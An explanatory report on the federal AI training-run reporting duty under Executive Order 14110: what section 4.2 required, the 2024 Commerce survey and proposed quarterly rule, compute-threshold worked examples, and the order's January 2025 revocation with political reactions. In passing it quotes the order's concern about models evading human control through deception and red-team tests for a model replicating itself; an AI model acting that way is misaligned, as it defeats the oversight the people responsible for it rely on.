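# The January 2025 revocation of Executive Order 14110 and the end of federal AI training-run reporting

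## What did Executive Order 14110 require AI developers to report?

US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 October 2023. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal bodies, on subjects from visas to civil rights. Section 4.2(a) affected AI developers most directly. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report to the government on the largest AI models they were training or planned to train, the security of those models and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. President Donald Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office (Congressional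 Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to the departments he runs. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines executive orders or grants a general power to issue them, although presidents are widely accepted to have that power (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*). An order has the force of law only where the president draws on his own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated to him. Biden based section 4.2(a) on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government demand information from companies about the industries that support national defence.

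Biden addressed the instruction to the Secretary of Commerce, so developers did not have to report anything until Commerce used the statute to request it. He gave the Secretary 90 days, a deadline that Harris and Jaikaran calculate as 28 January 2024. The order's closing provisions deny outside parties any enforceable right, so a citizen who thought Commerce was collecting too little could not have relied on the order in court. Richards points out that a later president can generally revoke an earlier order without asking Congress.

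### Training runs and computing power

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, in a fixed arrangement. During a training run, a computer feeds data through the model and gradually adjusts the numbers to improve the model's outputs. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, performed over the whole run.

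Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with a computer's speed, which is measured in operations per second. They give the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. The order used the total for models and the speed for clusters.

Section 4 does not explain why officials chose computing power as the sign of a model worth knowing about. Heim and Koessler set out researchers' case for it. Models trained with more compute tend to make fewer prediction errors (a regularity known as scaling laws), and models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, including in ways that someone could misuse. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, when there is no model to test, and a cloud provider can check it without learning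 how the model works. A developer that uses less compute to avoid the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model, which is less of a worry.

Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold excludes small firms. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that handled the reporting, proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024), it argued that small entities do not typically have the computing power needed to reach the thresholds.

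Still, compute does not measure danger. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls compute thresholds simple and clean, "albeit imprecise". Heim and Koessler recommend using them only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and basing further decisions on better evidence. A reporting requirement is a fairly modest use of such a filter, since the developer of a harmless model that exceeds the threshold only has to file some paperwork.

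### Which models counted

The order's name for its target was "dual-use foundation model". Under section 3(k), in the Federal Register's text of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), this meant an AI model that:

- learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels);
- has parameters numbering in the tens of billions or more;
- can be put to use in many different settings; and
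- shows, or with easy modification could show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The definition gave three examples of the last condition. A model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, or evade human control through deception or obfuscation. A model with such capabilities met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, such as training it to refuse to help with weapons.

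This last condition is hard to apply early, when the duty is supposed to start, because nobody can observe what a model does before it exists. The order addressed this partly by applying the duty to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models", so a firm could not wait for proof of danger before reporting. Until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, section 4.2(b) also applied the duty to "any model" trained with more than a stated amount of compute, whether or not anyone had shown it to be dangerous.

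### What companies had to report

Under Section 4.2(a)(i), developers had to report on three subjects "on an ongoing basis", but the section set no interval. BIS later proposed quarterly reports.

**Training activity.** Developers had to report "any ongoing or planned activities related to training, developing, or producing" these models. Because this included planned activities, the government was entitled to learn of a training run before it started. Developers also had to describe the physical and cybersecurity measures they used to protect the integrity of the training process against "sophisticated threats". An intruder who tampers with data or code during training might plant behaviour that later tests miss.

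Developers had to report who owned the model weights, who possessed them, and what measures protected them. The owner and possessor can differ, for instance when a developer stores its weights on a cloud company's machines. Protection matters because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it, and may be able to remove its safeguards. The order required developers to describe their protections but set no minimum standard for them.

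**Red-team results.** Red-teaming is structured testing for flaws and dangerous abilities, often by people who play the part of an attacker. Developers had to report how a finished model performed in red-team tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce agency, and what they had done in response. But Biden had given NIST 270 days to write that guidance and Commerce only 90 to start the reporting. The drafters filled the gap with an interim list. Until the guidance existed, companies had to hand over the results of any red-team testing they had conducted on four matters:

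- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- the discovery of software vulnerabilities and the development of exploits for them;
- the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events; and
- the possibility that the model could replicate or spread itself.

Section 4.2(a)(ii) separately required companies, individuals and other organisations that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. This duty also applied to those that trained no models, such as a cloud provider renting out machines.

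### The thresholds

Under the interim thresholds in Section 4.2(b), developers had to report models trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. (These are arithmetic operations on whole numbers and on numbers with a fractional part, respectively, and AI training mostly uses the second kind.) For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order gives no reason for the difference, but presumably the drafters thought that biological models are much smaller than language models and bear more directly on biological weapons.

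A cluster had to be reported if its machines were in a single data centre, were "transitively" connected by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. "Transitively" means that if machine A links to B and B links to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster.

In 2023, almost no existing model reached the general reporting threshold. Harris and Jaikaran cite estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, fell just short of it, and BIS still thought in September 2024 that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The drafters were aiming at the next generation of models. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer whose largest run used a quarter of the threshold would reach it a year later.

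Section 4.2(c) also used the 10^26 figure, but for a separate reporting requirement that is easy to confuse with the developers' duty. It directed Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who rented their machines to train a large model. The section was based on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and its interim test required both a training run above 10^26 operations and a cluster with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second.

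### Two worked examples

The examples here are illustrations with invented figures and do not describe any company's actual run.

Take a language model with 10^12 parameters. Its developer trains it on 2 × 10^13 tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. A common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter per token to pass the data forward through the model (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work backwards and calculate the adjustments. For a model with 10^12 parameters trained on 2 × 10^13 tokens, the total is 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. This is 20% over the threshold, so the developer would have had to report. With 1.6 × 10^13 tokens, the total would have been 9.6 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

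Training a smaller model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about a sixteenth of the threshold. The model would be large enough for the definition in section 3(k), but the interim test would not have covered it.

The result also depends on whether each multiplication and its addition count as one operation or two. If they count as one, the first total halves to 6 × 10^25 and falls below the threshold. The order did not specify which method to use. In 2024, BIS proposed counting them as two.

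For the second example, take a cluster exactly at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second. Real training runs never reach the theoretical peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. If this cluster averages 40% of its peak, it performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second and needs 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10^26 operations. Officials who knew where such clusters were would therefore have known who could complete a reportable run in about a month, but not everyone who could complete one eventually. A cluster a tenth of the size, which nobody had to report, would take about 290 days.

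An A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it would take about 320,500 of them to reach the cluster threshold. A chip's speed depends on its numerical precision, meaning how many bits it uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less exact. The 16-bit speed in the table comes from Heim and Koessler, and the other two rows are based on the assumption that speed doubles whenever the number of bits halves.

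| Precision | Peak operations per second, per chip | Chips needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 6.24 × 10^14 | about 160,000 |
| 16-bit | 3.12 × 10^14 | about 320,500 |
| 32-bit | 1.56 × 10^14 | about 641,000 |

The order did not specify a precision, so the same cluster could be above the reporting threshold or well below it, depending on which precision was used. The words "for training AI" arguably rule out formats that nobody uses to train models, but that still leaves room for dispute. Chip makers also advertise higher peak speeds that assume sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. The order did not specify whether to count those higher speeds either, but BIS later proposed to count speed "without sparsity".

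### Reports, not permission

Section 4 did not require companies to obtain a licence or any other approval before training or releasing a model. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had publicly supported licensing for advanced models, but Biden did not adopt it. The closest section 4 came was directing the Secretary of Homeland Security to send the president recommendations on regulating or overseeing models that might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

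Summaries of the order often blur the difference between requiring developers to report on red-teaming and security measures and requiring them to carry out those measures. The law firm Covington wrote in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that the order required "red-teaming and the reporting of information". Heim and Koessler's executive summary correctly says that companies must report on their security measures and share test results, but their introduction says the same companies must "conduct red-teaming, and secure the model weights". The American Institute of Physics (AIP) comes closer to the text in *AI Executive Order Sets Foundation for Regulation, Research, and STEM Visa Reforms*, which says developers had to keep the government "apprised of their work".

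Until NIST wrote its guidance, the red-team reporting requirement in section 4.2(a) covered only testing "that the company has conducted". A developer that had run no such tests could have told Commerce so, reported its training plans and security measures, and released the model the next day without breaching the section. The clause does seem to assume that developers would test their models once the guidance existed, and a company with no results to show might have faced uncomfortable questions.

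## What did the Commerce Department collect in 2024, and what would its proposed rule have added?

To carry out section 4.2(a), BIS sent AI companies a mandatory survey in January 2024, and in September it proposed a permanent rule that would have required them to report every quarter. Companies answered the survey, but BIS never finalized the rule, so no quarterly report was ever due.

### The survey of 26 January 2024

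BIS issued the survey two days before the order's deadline. It later wrote in the Federal Register that it had sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. A developer that BIS had overlooked therefore had no survey to answer. A cloud provider that trained no models of its own may not have received one either, although the order also covered owners of large computing clusters.

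The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told recipients of an earlier survey that it had completed more than 60 studies of American industries since 1986. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act obliges companies to respond to these surveys. In 2025, when BIS asked the White House budget office to renew its paperwork approval for them, it described its usual method in *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*. It sends each company a signed letter, a fact sheet and directions to a questionnaire, usually an Excel file. BIS once needed separate approval from the budget office for each survey, which could take a long time, but it now has a standing approval that covers them all. This probably helped BIS meet a 90-day deadline. The document lists five surveys conducted since the previous renewal, including a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment",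 almost certainly the one from January 2024, and studies of influenza vaccines and older types of computer chip.

The survey method was not an obvious fit for AI, though. A typical Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) survey asks about staff, finances, suppliers and research spending over three past years and one future year. It takes a company about 11 hours to complete, and BIS combines the answers in a report. On its survey page, BIS tells companies that it wants any forecasts only for "aggregate, statistical purposes". Biden's order instead called for facts about particular models: who was training them, who held the weights, and whether testers had found that they could help someone make a biological weapon. Combining those answers would remove most of their usefulness.

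BIS described the survey's contents only in general terms, as information "responsive to the requirements of section 4.2(a)". The questions therefore presumably covered the training plans, model weights, red-team results and computing clusters listed in the order.

### What the White House and Commerce said that month

On the day BIS issued the survey, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at an event at Stanford University's Hoover Institution that it would require companies "to share with us every time they train a new large language model" and to give officials the safety data for review. *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn US Government*, a press report reposted by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, quotes her and notes that she did not say when the requirement would take effect or what the government might do with the information.

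Three days later, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that agencies had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results". Companies also had to report computing clusters large enough to train such systems. The announcement did not mention a survey.

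The survey was probably narrower than the standing duty to report each new model that Raimondo and the White House both seemed to describe. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, called it a "pilot survey" and presented regular reporting as a new requirement, which would have been odd if companies already had to keep reporting. The survey may have asked for later updates, but BIS did not mention any when it described the survey.

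Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, described a more ambitious aim. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, quotes him as saying that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". A survey could help achieve that only if the answers arrived before release and someone in government could judge them. Boak also reported that companies had agreed on categories of safety test but did not yet have to follow a common standard, so officials would have had trouble comparing results across developers.

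Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, ran a public tracker of the order's instructions with two other Stanford groups. The White House considered both reporting duties "implemented", but the Stanford researchers rated them "in progress". They wrote that Commerce had not disclosed which companies had to comply, and that the duties needed continuing collection and evaluation. They also noted that Raimondo had not explicitly mentioned clusters, and they had found no further conclusive evidence by the end of May 2024.

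### Who received it, and what they sent back

Commerce did not name the recipients when it issued the survey or in October, when it announced that companies had replied. The names in circulation came from outside the department. The press report reposted at Stanford mentioned OpenAI, Google and Amazon as companies whose projects the government would now learn about. That report is good evidence of what Raimondo said but poor evidence of who received the survey, because it was written before Commerce had released any details and makes two mistakes about the order. It gives the 10^26 threshold as a speed per second, and it lists the ownership of training data where the order refers to model weights.

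In July 2024, Aaron Holmes used the Freedom of Information Act to ask NIST for everything that companies had sent to Commerce under section 4.2 (Holmes 2024, *AI disclosures*). He named Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, which were sensible guesses, and added "any other companies" in case he had missed some.

Section 705 bars the government from publishing survey answers unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defence. BIS has read this protection broadly. In the material for its earlier survey, it told companies that even their participation was exempt from freedom-of-information requests. If BIS took the same view of the AI survey, it could not release even a list of recipients in answer to a request like Holmes's.

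Officials did confirm that replies had arrived. In the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year* (2024), which it issued on the order's first anniversary, the administration announced that companies had notified Commerce of three things:

- the results of their red-team safety tests;
- their plans to train powerful models; and
- the large computing clusters they possessed.

The same sentence appears in the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), so the two announcements count as one piece of evidence. BIS supports this account in the Federal Register, where it refers to companies that had "completed the survey" by September. None of these accounts gives the number of replies, the models they covered or any test results. The anniversary announcements also leave out the ownership and protection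 of model weights, the order's second subject. Companies may well have answered questions about this, but no official confirmed it.

BIS thought that hardly any model in use exceeded the 10^26 threshold, so the confirmed red-team results came either from one of those few or, perhaps more likely, from smaller models. BIS sent the survey to companies it believed were heading for the threshold, and it may have asked them about whatever models they had.

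### From a survey to a standing rule

BIS released the proposed rule on 9 September 2024, and the Federal Register published it two days later. The public had until 11 October to comment. The rule would have added section 702.7 to the regulations that govern BIS's industrial surveys.

BIS justified the rule by the needs of the defence industry. It argued that makers of military aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software were already using AI and would want to build the most powerful models into their products. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies could make such models, whether the models worked reliably, how well their developers protected them, and what an enemy could do with them. Officials might also use the answers to decide whether to "stimulate development" of certain models. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced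 AI Developers* interpreted this as a hint of possible government funding. Buchanan's remark had been about safety before release, but section 705 is a power to study the industries behind national defence, so BIS had to show that its questions served that purpose.

The most important change from the survey was that any company planning a large training run would have had to notify BIS, so BIS would no longer have needed to guess which companies were planning one. The rule would also have required regular reports and set deadlines for companies' answers. Companies that had fully answered the survey would have had to report only additions and changes.

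### Who and what the rule covered

The reporting duty would have applied to any "covered U.S. person", meaning US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and any individual located in the United States. BIS added that a "company" could include a university or a research centre. A foreign developer's American subsidiary would have been covered, but a company formed abroad and training its models abroad would not.

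A covered person would have had to report if it engaged in either of two "applicable activities", or planned to within six months. The first was conducting an AI training run of more than 10^26 operations. Because this applied to "any AI model", a developer could not have avoided the first email by arguing that its model was harmless and not a dual-use foundation model. It could have made that argument in response to BIS's follow-up questions, which concerned dual-use foundation models.

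BIS also proposed how to count operations towards the total. Following what it called the industry convention, it would have counted a multiply-accumulate step (a multiplication and the addition that goes with it) as two operations, so a developer could not have halved its total by counting each step as one.

Fine-tuning also counted as training. It follows pre-training, the first and largest stage, and is meant to make a model more useful or better behaved. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model using people's ratings of its answers. BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and named both stages, but did not make clear whether to add their operations together. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for fine-tuning. The order applied to any "model that was trained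 using" more than 10^26 operations, so it would have covered this model, whose total is 1.1 × 10^26. BIS's text instead refers to a "training run" above that size. Neither stage is that large alone, so the developer would have to report only if the two counted as one run.

The second applicable activity was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large computing cluster. BIS kept the order's figure of 10^20 operations per second but changed the description of the cluster in two ways:

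| | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Networking speed between machines | over 100 gigabits per second | over 300 gigabits per second |
| Location | a single data centre | no such condition |

Raising the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second would have narrowed the reporting duty. It would have excluded a cluster whose machines were connected at 200 gigabits per second, which met the order's test, however many chips the cluster had. BIS gave no reason for choosing 300. Dropping the words about a single data centre could have widened the duty, because an operator with fast enough links between two buildings might have had to count them as one cluster. An operator could have disputed this, since the text still referred to "data center networking". Like the order, BIS did not specify the numerical precision of the arithmetic.

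The order had required anyone who possessed a large cluster to report it. Read literally, BIS's list covers coming into possession of a cluster but not continuing to own one. A cloud company that built its cluster in 2023 and did not receive the survey could have argued that it had nothing to report. BIS probably did not intend this, because it wrote in the rule's introduction that companies that "have developed" such clusters would have to submit information.

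BIS left models trained mainly on biological sequence data out of the quarterly system. It planned to cover them in a separate survey but gave no date or draft questions. A company training a protein model with 5 × 10^23 operations would not have had to send a quarterly email, even though its run was five times the order's threshold for such models.

### The quarterly timetable

The process began with an email to a BIS address. A company had to report applicable activities from the quarter that had just ended, and any it planned for the six months after the filing date. BIS gave the example of a notification due on 15 April, which had to include plans up to 15 October. The other dates follow the same pattern:

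| Email due | Quarter just ended | Plans to include, up to |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | January to March | 15 October |
| 15 July | April to June | 15 January |
| 15 October | July to September | 15 April |
| 15 January | October to December | 15 July |

Each quarterly email would have covered the next six months, so a company that planned early would have reported most runs twice before they began. BIS did not specify how firm a plan had to be. It included a definition of "knowledge" from the export-control rules but did not use the word in the section's requirements.

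After the email, BIS would send the company questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them. The questions would have to cover the order's three subjects (training, model weights and red-team results) and a fourth that BIS added, "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of these models or to national security risks. BIS presented all four as requirements of section 4.2(a)(i), but the text of that section, which Stanford HAI reproduced in full, lists only the first three. The fourth would have let BIS ask about almost anything related to safety. BIS also dropped the order's reference to NIST's testing guidance and asked for results from "relevant" red-team testing.

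If a notification or an answer was incomplete, BIS would tell the company, which would then have 14 days to send a corrected version. BIS could repeat this until it was satisfied, and it set no deadlines for itself. If BIS only wanted an answer clarified, the company would have seven days to respond and could ask for more time.

A company that stopped training large models had to confirm by email, in each of the next seven quarters, that it had no applicable activities. After the seventh confirmation, it did not have to report again until it had new activities to report.

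Under quarterly filing, a developer could still have finished a training run before having to report it. If a company had decided on 16 April to start a run that day, its next email would not have been due until 15 July. A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold needs about a month for a reportable run, so the run could have ended in mid-May, two months before BIS heard of it. With another 30 days to answer BIS's questions, the company might not have sent any test results until mid-August. Few developers could arrange a run of that size overnight, and most would have planned it well before a filing date. But a developer that wanted to avoid giving advance notice could have done so legally if it really did make its plans between two filing dates.

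### One company from start to finish

Suppose the rule had taken effect and an American company called Larkspur, which had never trained a large model, decided in March of year 1 to build one. The model will have 1.5 × 10^12 parameters and train on 2 × 10^13 tokens. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, the run needs about 1.8 × 10^26 operations. Larkspur rents a cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second from a cloud company, which is responsible for reporting the cluster. At 40% of peak speed, the run will take 52 days, from 1 August to 22 September. For simplicity, these figures include fine-tuning.

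Larkspur sends its first email on 15 April, because the run falls within the next six months. BIS replies with questions on 22 April, and Larkspur has until 22 May to answer. Larkspur describes its training plans and the security of the rented machines, but it has no red-team results because there is no model to test yet.

Larkspur does not explain in its answers who will possess the weights once they are stored on the cloud company's machines. BIS points this out on 2 June, and Larkspur has to send a corrected version by 16 June. On 20 June BIS asks Larkspur to clarify how it would detect an intruder, and Larkspur answers by 27 June. Training will not begin for another five weeks, but BIS already knows a fair amount about the model.

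On 15 July, Larkspur reports the planned run again, with any changes. Training starts on 1 August and ends on schedule. On 15 October, Larkspur sends a third email reporting that the run took place. BIS sends new questions on 22 October, this time about the finished model, and the answers are due on 21 November.

Larkspur releases the model to the public on 10 November. Nothing in BIS's proposal required a developer to wait. Larkspur sends in its red-team results 11 days later, on the last permitted day. If they show that the model is good at finding flaws in software, BIS learns this after the public has already been able to use it. BIS could have got the results sooner by sending its questions faster, but not before the results existed, and the next filing date after the run ended was 15 October anyway.

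Suppose Larkspur then stops training large models. The last quarter with anything to report was July to September of year 1. Larkspur sends its first "nothing to report" email on 15 January of year 2 and one on each filing date after that, until the seventh on 15 July of year 3. By then it has sent ten quarterly emails over 27 months about a single 52-day run, though most would have taken a few minutes to write. If it had planned another large run during that time, it would have had to report that run and later restart the count of seven.

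### How many companies, and how much work

When BIS published the proposal, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". The zero is striking because BIS had sent out a mandatory survey on the subject nearly eight months earlier. BIS may have kept the range wide to avoid revealing what companies had told it in confidence. It may also have been unsure which companies would count under its new definitions. It expected the number to grow as AI advanced, although Commerce could have limited the growth by raising the thresholds.

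The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, roughly 30 times the 11 hours BIS allows for one of its ordinary surveys. Divided among five, it is 1,000 hours each, or about half of a person's working year.

BIS did not estimate the dollar cost of these hours. For its other surveys, it values an hour of a respondent's time at $57.78, the pay of a fairly senior federal employee. At that rate, 5,000 hours would cost the whole industry about $289,000 a year. AI companies would have used lawyers, security staff and engineers who earn much more, but even at ten times the rate, the total would have been under $3 million a year, divided among some of the richest companies in the country.

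Reporting also carries the risk of a leak, which the hours do not measure. A file that lists planned training runs, the location of clusters and the defences around model weights would interest competitors and foreign intelligence services. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. Its draft had companies report their planned runs by email in the meantime.

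## How was the order revoked, and what did revocation change at once?

BIS had not finished its reporting rule when Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. He revoked Executive Order 14110 that day, and three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under it. Commerce no longer had a presidential instruction to collect reports, but it still had a proposed rule, survey answers and the statute it had used to demand those answers.

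### The promise to repeal

Trump first promised to revoke the order at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, within about two months of Biden signing it. The Washington Times (2024) quotes him as saying that on his first day he would "cancel Biden's artificial intelligence executive order" and ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech.

The Republican Party (2024) included the promise to repeal the order in the economic chapter of its election platform on 8 July 2024. It called Biden's action a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" and accused him of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The party promised instead to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Neither Trump's pledge nor the platform mentioned training-run reporting.

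Other opponents had been attacking the reporting duty for a year. In late January 2024, as BIS was issuing its survey, the tech lobby, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were objecting to Biden's use of emergency powers to compel information about large AI projects, according to the news story summarised in AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024). When BIS proposed its permanent rule, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative group, asked it to withdraw the proposal, calling the rule an "inappropriate use of emergency powers" and a threat to companies' confidential information. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act, which Congress had traditionally meant for boosting production and stockpiling goods. Revoking the order would not settle whether Biden had read the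 statute correctly.

### Executive Order 14148, 20 January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Section 2 of Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", which begins "The following executive actions are hereby revoked". He later put the total at 78 orders and memoranda in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Executive Order 14110 is item (ggg) on the list, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one imposing sanctions over unrest in the West Bank. The entry gives only the order's number, date and title (Federal Register, 2025).

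Trump revoked the whole order and did not single out the reporting duty in section 4.2, either to end it or to keep it. The opening statement of purpose in his revoking order is about diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation, and does not mention AI.

In practice, though, the reporting duty was probably the largest part of the order left to revoke, because most of Biden's deadlines had passed and agencies had written the reports he asked for. In *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* (2025), published that week, O'Brien and Parvini of the Associated Press called the duty to share information about powerful models the "one major piece that remained".

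In section 3, Trump also ordered two reviews. He told the directors of his Domestic Policy Council and National Economic Council to examine all federal actions taken under the revoked orders and to "rescind, replace, or amend such actions as appropriate". He gave his national security adviser 45 days, until 6 March 2025, to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind.

### Executive Order 14179, 23 January 2025

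Three days later, Trump signed an order specifically about AI. In section 2 of *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Section 5 started a second and more detailed review of what agencies had done under Biden's AI order:

1. Trump's advisers on science and technology, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security would review all "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions taken pursuant to" Executive Order 14110.
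2. Working with agency heads, they would identify any that "are or may be inconsistent with, or present obstacles to" the policy of AI dominance.
3. The agency heads would "suspend, revise, or rescind" those actions, or propose to do so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law".
4. If an agency could not finish immediately, it would grant "all available exemptions" in the meantime.

The test in the second step was easy to meet, since an action qualified if it "may be" an obstacle. The third step was more restrictive, because agencies still had to follow any formal procedure required to undo an action.

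O'Brien and Parvini noted that Trump did not name any policy that was holding AI back. He also set no deadline for finishing the review and did not require anyone to publish the results. The White House does not appear to have released a list of the actions the reviewers identified, so it is hard to tell how thorough they were or whether they considered the reporting rule specifically. They may not have needed to consider it, since Eric Gastfriend, who ran the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, told the AP that agencies had already frozen their work on Biden's AI policies after the first order.

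Executive Order 14179 set deadlines for its other tasks. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI, and Trump's advisers had 180 days to write an AI action plan, which the White House published in July 2025.

Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, though some official accounts credit Executive Order 14179, issued on 23 January. The notes to the federal statute book, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, attribute the revocation to section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, and the text of the 23 January order already refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". But the White House's fact sheet for that order, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), lists the revocation among the things that "today's executive order" did. Trump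 made the same claim in December 2025, when he wrote in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that he had used Executive Order 14179 to revoke his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry".

### The reasons the administration and its allies gave

The White House's fact sheet for the 23 January order gives two main reasons: that Biden had created "unnecessarily burdensome requirements for companies developing and deploying AI", which would stifle innovation and threaten America's technological lead, and that AI should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The first complaint fits the reporting duty better than almost anything else in Biden's order, because most of the order's instructions were to federal agencies rather than companies.

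The fact sheet does not estimate the reporting burden. BIS had put it at only 5,000 hours a year for the whole industry, and critics seem to have worried more about what reporting might lead to. In the summer of 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said he feared the United States would "deliberately hamstring ourselves through onerous regulations" while China pressed ahead, according to *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025), an AP report in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

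The comparison with China became more pressing on the day of the revocation, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it described as "on par" with OpenAI's technology (The Washington Times, 2025). BIS's rule would not have applied to a Chinese company training its models in China, so American developers would have had paperwork that DeepSeek did not. But that paperwork would have taken a few hundred hours per company, which would hardly have decided which country led in AI.

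Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made the ideological case in the Washington Examiner's *Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order* (2025). He argued that Biden's approach gave agencies closed-door access to the most powerful models and so let them press developers for "fixes" before release. He called it "a blatant attempt to encode censorship into AI from the start". Section 4.2 does not support much of this, because it required companies to send reports but did not give officials access to a model or the power to order changes. The interim list of red-team subjects also left out bias and speech.

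Cochrane's concern applies more strongly to the rule that BIS proposed later. BIS wanted the broad power to request any information on "safety and reliability", which officials could have used to put informal pressure on a company. There is no public evidence that they did so with the 2024 survey.

Some allies objected mainly to how Biden had acted. When the Republican platform came out, Adam Thierer, a technology policy specialist at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that "The White House should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree" (R Street Institute, *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*). After the revocation, Americans for Prosperity praised Trump for "preserving the proper limits of presidential emergency powers". This objection would apply to compulsory reporting even if the paperwork were light, but Congress could answer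 it by passing a law.

Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale, welcomed the new administration but had mixed views of the order. He told the AP that it was too long, declined to say what was harmful about it, and added that there were "some parts of it that we strongly agree with".

### The response of those who regretted the repeal

Alondra Nelson, acting director of the White House science office earlier in Biden's term, called the revocation a "politically motivated repeal with no thoughtful replacement". She told the AP that the 23 January order seemed "backward looking" because agencies would have to review programmes already helping people.

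Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and another former Biden adviser, was more concerned about companies. He told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that they might pause their safety measures and resist working with safety institutes abroad. He said the industry had long argued that it could adopt good practices voluntarily, and that the country was now running a "live experiment" to test that claim.

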